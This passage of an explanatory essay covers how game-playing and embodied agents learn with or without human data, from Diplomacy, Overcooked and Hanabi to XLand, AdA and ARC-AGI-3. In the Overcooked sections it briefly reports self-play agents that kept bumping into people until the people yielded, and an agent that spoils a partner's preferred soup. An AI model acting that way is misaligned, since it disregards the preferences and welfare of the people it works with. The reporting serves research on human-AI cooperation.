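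Chess and Go escape this problem because every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the same result. Competition also makes other people's mistakes harmless to the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and takes a branch worth 3, then gets 7 when the person blunders. In the cooperative game, it takes the branch where a perfect partner would bring them both 8, but the person makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst result available.

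### Diplomacy without human games

The board game Diplomacy mixes competition with cooperation. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so each ally has to guess what the other will do.

In the "no-press" version of Diplomacy, players can't send messages, but they still communicate through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how players support a neighbour's unit to propose an alliance, or order a convoy to Switzerland to propose a draw, although the rules don't give the Switzerland order that meaning. The paper's program, DipNet, learned from about 156,000 human games, and most later programs also started from human play.

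Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained the first one that didn't. Their program, DORA, first had to cope with the number of possible moves. A player may have up to 17 units with an average of 26 legal orders each, and one turn often allows more than 10²⁰ combinations. DORA narrows them down in a loop much like AlphaZero's:

1. A policy network proposes moves for every player, and the program keeps the most probable ones.
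2. The program simulates combinations of these moves, and a value network rates the positions that result.
3. Over many imaginary rounds, each player shifts towards the moves it would have done better to choose. This approximates an equilibrium among the candidates.
4. Training moves the value network towards the equilibrium's value and the policy network towards its moves.

The loop can't learn a good move that the policy network never proposes. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues show, Austria has only two moves that dislodge a key French unit, and a random choice finds one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore also tries variants of its candidate moves. To make one, it picks a random place on the map and gives new random orders to the player's units next to it. If the best variant improves on the current equilibrium, it joins the candidates. In a two-player version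 of the game, agents trained with this step reached an Elo rating of 1,023, compared with 927 without it and 956 when the extra moves were completely random. The step uses the designers' insight that neighbouring units need to act together, instead of human examples.

DORA became superhuman at the two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Top human players could practise against it as much as they liked before the games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 78% after a correction for luck. As with KataGo, an opponent trained only to beat DORA succeeded, winning about 86% of games against DORA's strongest configuration.

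The results were different in the full game. Bakhtin and colleagues had one agent play against six copies of another, so equally good agents would each score one seventh, or 14.3%, on average. SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier programs, had learned from human games and also looked one turn ahead.

| Other agent | DORA's score alone among six of them | Their score alone among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
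| DipNet (human games) | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot (human games and search) | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Self-play started from human games | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA, second training run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

DORA plays very well among copies of itself, and a lone SearchBot almost always loses to them. But when DORA plays with six SearchBots, it scores slightly less than an equal share. Some of its skill carries over, since it does better than average among DipNets, which are weaker players. But two DORAs that differ only in their random starting point also do badly when they play together. DORA's trouble with human-like partners therefore looks like a larger version of the driving problem, with each training run settling on its own way to cooperate.

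The agent in the third row had nearly the same training as DORA but started from networks trained on human games. Playing alone with six SearchBots, it scored 36.3%, more than three times DORA's 11.0%. This is close to the matched comparison that Go lacks, and here the human start helped a great deal. However, the human-started agent also skipped the search for new moves, and it did best when its proposed moves kept coming from the original human-trained network. All the other players in these tests were programs.

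### Staying close to human play

Starting from human games isn't enough if self-play then drifts away from them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept their next agent, Diplodocus, close to human play by subtracting a KL penalty from each player's reward u:

$$\tilde{u}(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

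Here τ is a policy that imitates people and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Q(a) is the expected reward of move a, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.05 more. With λ = 0.1, the agent plays B about 15% of the time, and with λ = 0.01, about 94%. If the moves are equally good, the exponentials cancel and the agent plays each move as often as people do, whatever λ is. So the penalty matters most when the options earn equal reward, as when choosing which side of the road to drive on. In AlphaStar, the same kind of penalty mainly stopped the agent from abandoning strategies too early.

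People differ in skill, so during training Diplodocus assumes that some players have a high λ and play much like the imitator, while others have a low λ and play closer to the best move. In a match it uses a low λ for its own moves, so it searches for the best way to play among people instead of playing like an average person.

In games against a varied set of programs, two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. DORA scored 13%, and an agent that started from human-trained networks but had no KL penalty scored 15%. Most of the advantage of starting from those networks had disappeared during self-play.

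Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty in training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty in training | 26% | 3 |
| Agent trained to exploit the imitator | 23% | 6 |
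| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, and the standard errors of three or four percentage points are too large to place Diplodocus above the best human players, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. But Diplodocus scored far higher than DORA. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and all would most like to cooperate with one. DORA trained without any human games, and its 13% is close to an equal share, so self-play had taught it much of what the game requires, though not enough to reach the top when playing with people.

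### Cicero and negotiation in words

Diplomacy players normally negotiate in private messages between turns. Bakhtin and colleagues write that a self-play agent trained from scratch with a free channel for messages "would almost certainly not converge to using English". Cicero, Meta's program for the full game, learned English from human data.

Meta's Diplomacy team described Cicero in *Science* in 2022. They further trained a language model, already trained on internet text, on messages from about 40,000 human games. They trained the part that plans moves using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, similar to that of Diplodocus. The planner predicted what everyone would do, given the board and the conversation so far, and chose moves for Cicero and moves for Cicero to encourage the other player to make. The language model then wrote a message to match those moves. It could do this because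 the team had labelled the human messages with the moves their writers probably had in mind. Further filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, and its average score of 25.8% was about twice that of its human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Reward improved its choice of moves, but no part of the system learned the meaning of words from winning or losing.

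### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues turned the video game Overcooked into a test of pure cooperation. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Both receive the same reward.

In a cooperative cooking game, agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with a program that imitated people. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the bottom one. In another, they would walk only clockwise or only anticlockwise at particular points, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

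Another agent learned by reinforcement while playing with a model trained to imitate people. Only about 16 recorded human games were available per kitchen, and half of that data was used to train a separate imitator for testing. With 60 real people, the agent trained with the imitator beat the self-play agents in three of five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than with simulated people, probably because real people worked out how the inflexible self-play agents played and adapted to them.

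Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind soon found a way to do without the recordings. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), they trained 32 separate self-play agents and saved each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96 of these frozen partners, a method they call fictitious co-play. Separate runs settle on different habits, so the new agent has to watch for its partner's habits. The untrained and half-trained versions stand in for people who are still learning. When paired with an imitation of a person, the new agent delivered 10.6 dishes per game if it had trained with these versions and 4.7 if it had not.

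In a study with 114 people, the agent trained by fictitious co-play scored higher than agents trained by ordinary self-play and an agent trained with an imitated human partner. People also preferred it. The comparison with the imitated partner was weak, though, because that partner was built from half of five recorded games per kitchen. The study shows that varied artificial partners can be better than a poor model of people, but it did not test a good one. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

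Agents trained in one kitchen are of little use as partners in another. Carroll and colleagues had wondered whether practice in many kitchens would force self-play to find more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using a generator that can make about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Their agent trained only with itself. When it played with 80 people in two kitchens it had never seen, it scored higher than fictitious co-play agents that had trained in those kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner partly random and learns to predict its actions. But people rated the agent trained in many kitchens as the better partner, and it bumped into them less. Its score may have been lower partly because it adapted to people who played badly.

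Varying the kitchens doesn't remove private conventions altogether. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler game. Two agents earn reward only by standing on the same one of two goals, much like drivers choosing a side of the road. An agent trained by self-play across many goal positions coped well with new positions but did much worse with a new partner. To vary both partners and environments, Zhang and colleagues trained several partners by self-play across generated worlds, then trained another agent with this group. That agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what its partner will do. It scored about twice as much as the ordinary self-play agent when both the partner and the positions were new.

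In Overcooked, their agent scored highest with 73 people among six methods, none of which trained on human play. People also found it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. The study left out E3T and any agent trained with a model of people, so we can't tell from it how much human data could still add. But it is strong evidence that an agent can learn to be a good Overcooked partner without human data. A player can see everything the partner does, and a wrong guess loses only a second or two, so there is usually time to notice the partner's habits and adapt to them.

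### Hints in Hanabi

Players have much less room to adapt in the card game Hanabi. They see everyone's cards except their own and must together play cards in the right order, using a limited number of hints about colour or rank. The maximum score is 25, and three mistakes end the game with a score of zero.

Self-play programs come close to the maximum score in Hanabi. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 24.61, and Ataraxos's record in the game also came from play with AI partners. Yet *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that teams of learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero. The agents rely on private codes. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives the example of a hint of "red" that means "play your second card", whatever colour that card is.

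Other-play is a training method meant to stop agents from inventing codes that a stranger couldn't guess. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 when paired with itself. Two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

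Other-play finds it by relabelling the partner's world at random during training, in ways that leave the game unchanged:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

Here φ is a random relabelling, such as a shuffle of the nine identical levers. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, so a code that gives red a special meaning no longer works. Agents trained this way scored higher with separately trained partners. In preliminary tests, they also scored higher with people than the best self-play agents did.

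Other-play avoids arbitrary choices where it can, but it can't make them correctly. On the road, it would swap left and right for the partner half the time, and the expected reward would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every p. The agent has nothing to learn from. Hu and colleagues point out that people often solve such problems through shared background, as when two friends who have lost each other in New York both think of the same meeting place. Their method deliberately excludes that information.

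Even in Hanabi, other-play leaves some conventions in place. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that other-play agents tend to hint a card's rank to mean "play this". The equivalent convention with colours hardly ever appeared until the researchers gave the agent extra reward for colour hints.

*Off-Belief Learning* goes further by training an agent to interpret a partner's earlier actions as if they came from a fixed, simple policy, such as one that acts at random. The agent then takes a hint of "red" to mean only that the card is red. This produces literal play that a stranger can follow. Repeating the process with the learned policy as the new fixed policy lets conventions develop from literal meanings more predictably. But according to the paper, literal play can't master Hanabi, because there are too few hints to spell everything out. Good players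 have to agree on what hints mean beyond their literal content.

People have developed their own conventions for Hanabi. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average score of 17 for pairs of people on a popular Hanabi site, and 15 for the best rule-based programs playing with people. Those programs used hand-written human conventions, and people preferred them to learning agents even though the learning agents had become slightly stronger. Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 two-player games from the same site, played by people who follow a shared set of conventions. The average score in these games is 23.4, though the players are probably also more experienced, which would explain part of the difference.

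To make testing cheaper, Dizdarević and colleagues trained artificial partners to imitate play from more than 100,000 human games, then trained them further using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They paired these partners with several kinds of agent, including agents trained by other methods that need no human data, an agent trained with an imitated human, and the language model DeepSeek-R1. They concluded in 2025 that building agents compatible with people in games with hidden information is still very difficult with current methods. Agents trained without human data have had much more success with people in Overcooked than in Hanabi.

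### Invented codes and drifting English

Words work like Hanabi hints but have far more possible meanings. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reduces the problem to a very simple game. One player sees whether the hand is A or B and sends one of two signals, which the others must act on. Either signal can stand for either hand. After 30 separate self-play runs, players who had learned opposite codes misunderstood each other.

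With more symbols, the codes become unreadable to people as well. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues gave one agent one of 64 possible objects and had another find out two of its properties, such as its colour and shape, by exchanging symbols. When the agents had plenty of symbols, the answering agent gave every object its own symbol, so the agents earned their reward but the questions were pointless. Separate symbols for separate properties appeared only after the researchers cut the vocabulary to a handful of symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between turns. Even then, chance determined which symbol meant "blue".

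Agents that have learned English from human examples can lose it during reinforcement learning. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to imitate 5,808 human negotiations over how to divide books, hats and balls, then had them negotiate with each other for reward. When both agents kept learning, their messages diverged from human language because the reward depended only on the deal. The researchers prevented this by freezing one of the two agents and mixing in further training on human dialogues.

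Sensible-looking English can drift in meaning too. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), one agent translated French into English and another translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. When they were rewarded only for the final German, the German improved but the intermediate English got worse. A reward for likely English sentences kept the English grammatical, but the agents preserved meaning best when they also had to connect the sentences to pictures. In these experiments, as with Diplodocus, human data had to keep influencing the agents during reinforcement learning.

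### Learning norms from reward

Some norms seem to emerge from reward alone. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent's habit of keeping out of people's way is a general norm of cooperation, which it learned because collisions waste time in almost any kitchen. Reward can teach such a norm without human examples because breaking it hurts both players, whoever they are.

When several conventions would work equally well, an agent has to learn from people which one they follow, but it may not need much data. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, for example, guided self-play towards a group's existing convention by adding a small amount of the group's observed behaviour to the training.

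People also want things that the reward leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, which takes more steps. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with partners that all pursue the game's reward efficiently, so they all make onion soup. The agent then spoils the person's tomato soup. Adding more partners of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because they would make onion soup too.

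Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and may produce a poor partner if that reward fits badly with how people approach a task. They also write that nothing guarantees the agent will respect its partner's preferences, intentions or welfare. As a possible remedy, they propose collecting data on people's preferences and using it to adjust or screen agents before deployment.

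## Agents trained in procedurally generated worlds

Training in many generated kitchens helped Overcooked agents work with unfamiliar partners in kitchens they had never seen. DeepMind has tried the same idea with far more variety, using a program to generate the games as well as the places. This method, called procedural generation, usually combines ready-made parts at random. Silver, Singh and colleagues expect an agent in a rich enough environment to acquire general abilities because those abilities earn reward. If they are right, training on millions of different tasks, without any human data, should produce skills that transfer to new tasks.

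### How XLand builds and selects tasks

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents from scratch in DeepMind's XLand simulator. Each XLand task combines a world, a game and co-players.

The world is a small 3D landscape of floors and ramps. It contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple and yellow. Each player carries a gadget that can either freeze an object for five seconds or remove an object or another player for three seconds.

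The game gives each player a goal, made up of simple relations such as being near, seeing or holding something. The generator joins these with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the goal

$$g = \big[\text{hold}(\text{me, purple sphere}) \wedge \text{near}(\text{me, yellow sphere})\big] \vee \text{see}(\text{me, opponent})$$

is true whenever the player holds a purple sphere near a yellow one, or can see the opponent. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is not to be seen.

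The co-players are other agents whose weights no longer change. They have goals of their own, which the learner can't see.

A task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and gives one point for every step on which the goal is true. The agent receives a first-person image and its goal but not its reward, so it must judge from the image whether it has succeeded. There are more than 10¹⁶ possible landscapes of 9 by 9 tiles, and about 200 relations yield more than 10³⁷ two-player games. Each agent in the final round of training played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). This came to 3.4 million different tasks and 200 billion steps, or roughly 850 years of play at normal speed.

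Most random tasks are useless for training at any given moment, because the agent either never earns a point or has nothing left to learn. XLand therefore tests each task before using it. The agent plays it ten times, and so does a player that acts at random. With the example thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give, the agent trains on the task only if:

1. it never scores above 450, so it hasn't mastered the task;
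2. it beats the random player by more than 2 points every time, so the task isn't hopeless;
3. the random player averages less than 5 points, so success requires some skill.

As the agent improves, easy tasks start to fail the first test and harder ones start to pass the second. This creates a curriculum automatically, whereas in Generals.io people chose the stages. Several agents train side by side with different thresholds, and the program occasionally replaces a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly changes the copy's thresholds.

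Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents in this way. Each generation after the first began by learning to match the action probabilities of the previous generation's best agent, a technique called distillation. That agent also joined the pool of co-players.

The first two generations of agents were rewarded alternately for reaching their goal and for undoing it. This encouraged them to learn how to change things, whereas the normal reward gives an agent that stumbles on a rewarding position a reason to leave everything alone. Later generations used the normal reward.

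With both task selection and the alternating reward, agents trained from random weights for 16 billion steps earned at least some reward in 84% of tasks. Agents trained without these aids learned nothing useful, so variety alone was not enough to get learning started.

### What the XLand agents could do

Scores on different tasks are hard to compare. Almost 900 points may be easy when the goal is to stand near a sphere in plain sight, while 200 could be excellent in a close contest. So Stooke and colleagues divide an agent's score by the score that the best known mixture of trained agents can guarantee in the same game, then look at percentiles of these normalised scores. A 10th percentile of 82% means that the agent reaches at least 82% of the reference score in nine tasks out of ten. Low percentiles reveal complete failure on a few tasks, which an average would hide. One agent counts as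 better than another only if it does at least as well at every percentile up to the median, and better at one or more.

The test set contained 11,746 tasks that DeepMind had kept out of training.

| | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because the reference agents for the test came from earlier in the project. Stooke and colleagues judged the tasks where the agent never scored to be impossible even for a person; some required an uncooperative opponent to pick something up. They conclude that the agent scores in every test task a person could solve. But a single rewarded step out of 900 counts as scoring, and the reference scores come from other agents, so these results don't show how well the agent plays compared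 with people.

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp leading to it, a situation the generator never produced. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. It may have been searching for a solution, or it may just have had a habit of moving objects around when nothing works. DeepMind acknowledged in its announcement that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it occurs consistently.

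In one task, the agent should have built a bridge across a chasm, but it fell in and could not get out. Its training had never included a pit without an exit. It also failed when it needed several ramps to climb several floors. In another task, the co-player would follow the agent anywhere, and the agent only had to lead it to a particular floor. The agent never did, because that required experimenting with the co-player's behaviour.

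With a little more training, the agent could learn that last task. Stooke and colleagues gave it 30 minutes, or 100 million steps, on each of several hand-written tasks and compared it with agents that started from random weights. The trained agent averaged 39% of the 900-point maximum before the extra practice and 77% after it. The other agents averaged 9% and earned nothing in most of the tasks. The trained agent's earlier practice on generated tasks had taken 200 billion steps and used no recordings of people. Such practice can therefore give an agent a useful starting point, as human video did for OpenAI's Minecraft agent.

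### An agent that learns during the test

The XLand agent had one attempt at a new task and had to rely on behavior it had learned in training. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor, AdA (Adaptive Agent), that can learn from several attempts.

Each attempt, or trial, lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. After a trial, the world returns to its starting state, but AdA keeps its memory until a new task begins. Its policy has the form π(a|h), where h is everything it has seen and done since the first trial. Unlike the earlier agent, AdA also sees its reward. Training counts the reward from all the trials, so what AdA discovers in the first trial can increase its reward in later ones. This leads the network to develop its own method of learning, which relies on its memory while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call the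 approach meta-reinforcement learning.

Bauer and colleagues added "production rules" to XLand to give AdA something to discover. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. To solve a task, the agent may have to trigger up to four rules in order. Triggering other rules can make the task unsolvable, and the generator hides some or all of the rules from the agent. The training pool held 25 billion tasks, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 combinations of goals and rules.

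The best curriculum kept an archive of 1,000 tasks and ranked them by how badly AdA had predicted its own reward. At each step, the error is

$$\left| r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - v_t \right|$$

where v is AdA's estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose it expects 10 more points, then receives 1 and now expects another 14. Ignoring the discount, the error is 5. A large error suggests that AdA still has something to learn from the task. The ranking uses only the last trial, because surprises in earlier trials may simply mean that AdA is exploring. A fifth of the time, AdA trained on a task from the archive. Otherwise it tried a new one, which replaced the lowest-ranked task in the archive if its error was larger. Both this curriculum and a filter like the one in the first XLand did far better than picking tasks at random.

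Large networks were hard to train from random weights. After 22 billion steps, one with 265 million parameters in its memory component did worse than one with 23 million. Bauer and colleagues therefore trained a small agent from scratch first. For its first four billion steps, the large agent also learned to reduce the KL divergence between the small agent's policy and its own, and it then clearly outperformed the small network. AlphaStar's designers had used KL divergence to keep their agent close to human play, but the small agent here was trained without human data.

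One hand-written task, "Wrong Pair Disappears", shows how AdA learns. The goal is to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one at first. One hidden rule creates the cube when the agent finds the right combination of objects, and a second destroys objects the agent needs. The agent can't climb back up some drops, and it can see only part of the landscape at a time.

In the first trial or two, AdA tries combinations of objects. If it triggers the wrong rule, it loses the objects and fails that trial, but the next trial restores them and AdA still remembers what happened. Once it has made the cube, it spends later trials collecting the right objects by shorter routes. By the eighth trial, after at most about five minutes of play, it scores almost as well as a version whose weights were trained on the hand-written tasks.

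However, AdA doesn't seem to plan its exploration around the time available. Its score in the first trial is the same whether it has one trial or eight, although an agent with seven more trials could give up some reward early on to learn more. Bauer and colleagues say this may be the best strategy in XLand or a limitation of their training.

### AdA and people

Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the kinds of rules they would meet. AdA and the people both improved with more trials, and AdA improved at least as quickly on most tasks. Some people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

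This is good evidence that AdA can work out an unfamiliar XLand task in minutes, as people can, but not that it learns as efficiently as people overall. AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play, while the people had 23 tasks and a lifetime of other experience.

One exception was a task called "Spacer Tool", in which two objects must come together but break if the player lifts or touches them. People worked out that they could push the objects with a third one, but AdA didn't. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA did better than people in a task that required handling eight objects on a high plateau without knocking them off, probably because it demands fine control.

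The researchers also tested whether human demonstrations would help. In six tasks, a person controlled the agent in the first trial while AdA watched through the same camera. In two of the tasks, including a short walk to a hidden pyramid, AdA then did almost perfectly. But watching someone solve Spacer Tool didn't enable AdA to solve it. The demonstrations could show AdA which of its existing skills to use, but none gave it a new one, which would probably have required further training.

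### What carried over to new tasks

AdA and its predecessor both coped with tasks they had never seen, but the parts of those tasks were familiar.

| | XLand agent (2021) | AdA (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| New in the tests | Landscapes, goals, co-players | Landscapes, goals, sets of rules |
| Fixed throughout | Controls, physics, three colours, four shapes, a list of relations | Controls, physics, three colours, four shapes, a list of relations |
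| Attempts at each test task | One | Up to 13 in the main tests |
| Training | 200 billion steps | 100 billion steps |

The agents generalised to new combinations of a fixed set of objects, relations and types of rule. For AdA, this included discovering hidden rules by experiment, a more impressive kind of generalisation than recognising a new maze.

Neither project tested language. AdA receives its goal as six numbers, although DeepMind's announcement describes the goals as text. The numbers represent a relation, the shapes and colours of two objects, and whether to negate the relation. A reader commenting on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* warned that calling such goals language would make people overestimate the result. The agents also never saw a photograph or a task from outside the simulator. A second version of AdA learned to divide work with a partner, but the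 tests paired it only with a copy of itself or a player that acted at random, so they provide little evidence about whether it could cooperate with people.

### Wider generators since AdA

DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a larger successor to AdA that learned without human data. Later work on the idea mostly used simpler worlds that many researchers could run. XLand-MiniGrid, an open-source project, rebuilt AdA's goals and production rules on a flat grid, where a single graphics card can simulate millions of steps a second. Experiments on this kind of learning need much less computing power on the grid, but it leaves out the 3D vision and movement.

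Kinetix, which researchers at the University of Oxford released in 2024, varies the agent's body as well as its surroundings. Its generator connects 2D shapes with joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without letting it touch a red one, but depending on the arrangement, this can require walking, grasping, balancing or playing something like a simple video game. An agent trained on tens of millions of random arrangements could solve some levels designed by people without further practice. When it practised on a difficult level, it did much better than agents that started from random weights, and it solved some levels that they never did. These results repeat XLand's main finding in a simulator from another group. However, all the levels share the same physical laws and the same kind of goal.

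DeepMind's newer agents for 3D worlds start from human data. SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, builds on the company's language model Gemini and learned partly from recordings of people playing commercial video games. It can follow written instructions in games it didn't train on, and it can improve by practising alone, with Gemini suggesting tasks and judging the attempts. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at NYU, called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system for several games hadn't succeeded. He considers playing in real time from images alone particularly hard.

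SIMA 2 also played in worlds created by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that turns a text prompt into a 3D scene and generates each image as the player moves. Programmers don't have to list the shapes and rules a world may contain, so such a generator could offer far more variety than XLand. But the Genie models learned what worlds look like from large collections of video, so an agent trained only in Genie worlds would still depend on human data, even if it never copied a human action.

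SIMA 2 handles language and realistic images, which AdA was not designed to do. But its results can't show whether training in varied worlds would have been enough to produce these abilities, because SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, which had already been trained on human data.

### Unfamiliar games for both kinds of agent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that could test agents trained with and without human data on equal terms. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, using at most five keys, an undo action and clicks on cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go", and draw only on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and other agents. The score depends on how few actions an agent needs compared with people.

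Random play makes almost no progress in the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose designers let random players take a million steps to check that they couldn't beat any level after the first. An agent that started from random weights in each game would need a very good way of exploring. Under the limits reported in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an entry in a six-game preview contest could take at most 96,000 steps in a single game. In XLand, agents that started from random weights usually failed even with 100 million steps.

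A small network nevertheless won that preview contest. It learned during play which actions would change the screen, and used this to explore more efficiently than it would have by acting at random. It scored only about 13%, but the language models of the time did worse.

Pretrained models have since improved greatly. In March 2026, leading systems scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the standard software for connecting models to the games, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. With different connecting software, the same model scored 99.9%, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also with the different software.

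Memory explains part of the improvement, as it did for AdA. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one public game once it could keep its reasoning from previous moves and condense it when it grew too long. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

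Smaller pretrained models do well too. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built an agent on an open Chinese language model that ran on a single graphics card. It scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, and its weights aren't trained on the test games. The agent tries a few actions to test an idea about a game's rules, then records which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. This resembles AdA's trials, except that Frieder's agent keeps its discoveries in written notes.

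The 25 public games are a weak test. In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) found a trivial strategy for each, such as repeating a single action. This casts doubt on results from those games, but GPT-6 Astra scored its 62.7% on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

Human text doesn't contain the solutions to new games, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by teaching the models how to form and test hypotheses. But pretraining may not fully explain the models' success. Companies can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train their models on them with reinforcement learning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. As evidence, it cites a Google model that used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned the code or the test. If something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3,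 the models' success would be partly due to the kind of training that produced AdA.

Training an agent like AdA from scratch on millions of generated puzzle games, then testing it on the hidden ARC games under the same limits as the language models, would separate the two explanations. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The comparison available today is between models with enormous training budgets and a small network that learned each game from nothing.

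### Does the generator set the limit?

People who expect variety to be enough can fairly say that nobody has tried very much of it. Bauer and colleagues trained their single-player AdA in five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and it was still improving when they stopped. Networks with more parameters did better after the same number of steps, especially on the tasks where AdA was weakest. A longer memory helped as well, and so did a pool of 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million. (At equal computing cost, performance peaked at a medium size, though they suspect that inefficient code counted against the largest networks.)

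Sceptics reply that an agent learns only what its generator makes useful. In its announcement, DeepMind made a milder version of this point, calling the learning process "limited only by the expressivity of the environment space and agent neural network". The agents' failures fit the sceptics' view. The XLand agent fell into pits because training pits always had a way out, and AdA didn't use one object to push another because it had hardly ever needed to during training.

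In an AdA experiment that bears directly on the dispute, Bauer and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on two pools of tasks. The pools had the same number of tasks and similar goals and rules, but one had varied landscapes, while every task in the other took place in an empty room. With varied landscapes, performance kept improving with network size, up to the largest tested. In the empty room, it began to fall beyond 42 million parameters. The comparison isn't exact because the two groups of networks had learned from different teachers, but it suggests that a huge number of tasks doesn't help larger networks much if the tasks are too alike.

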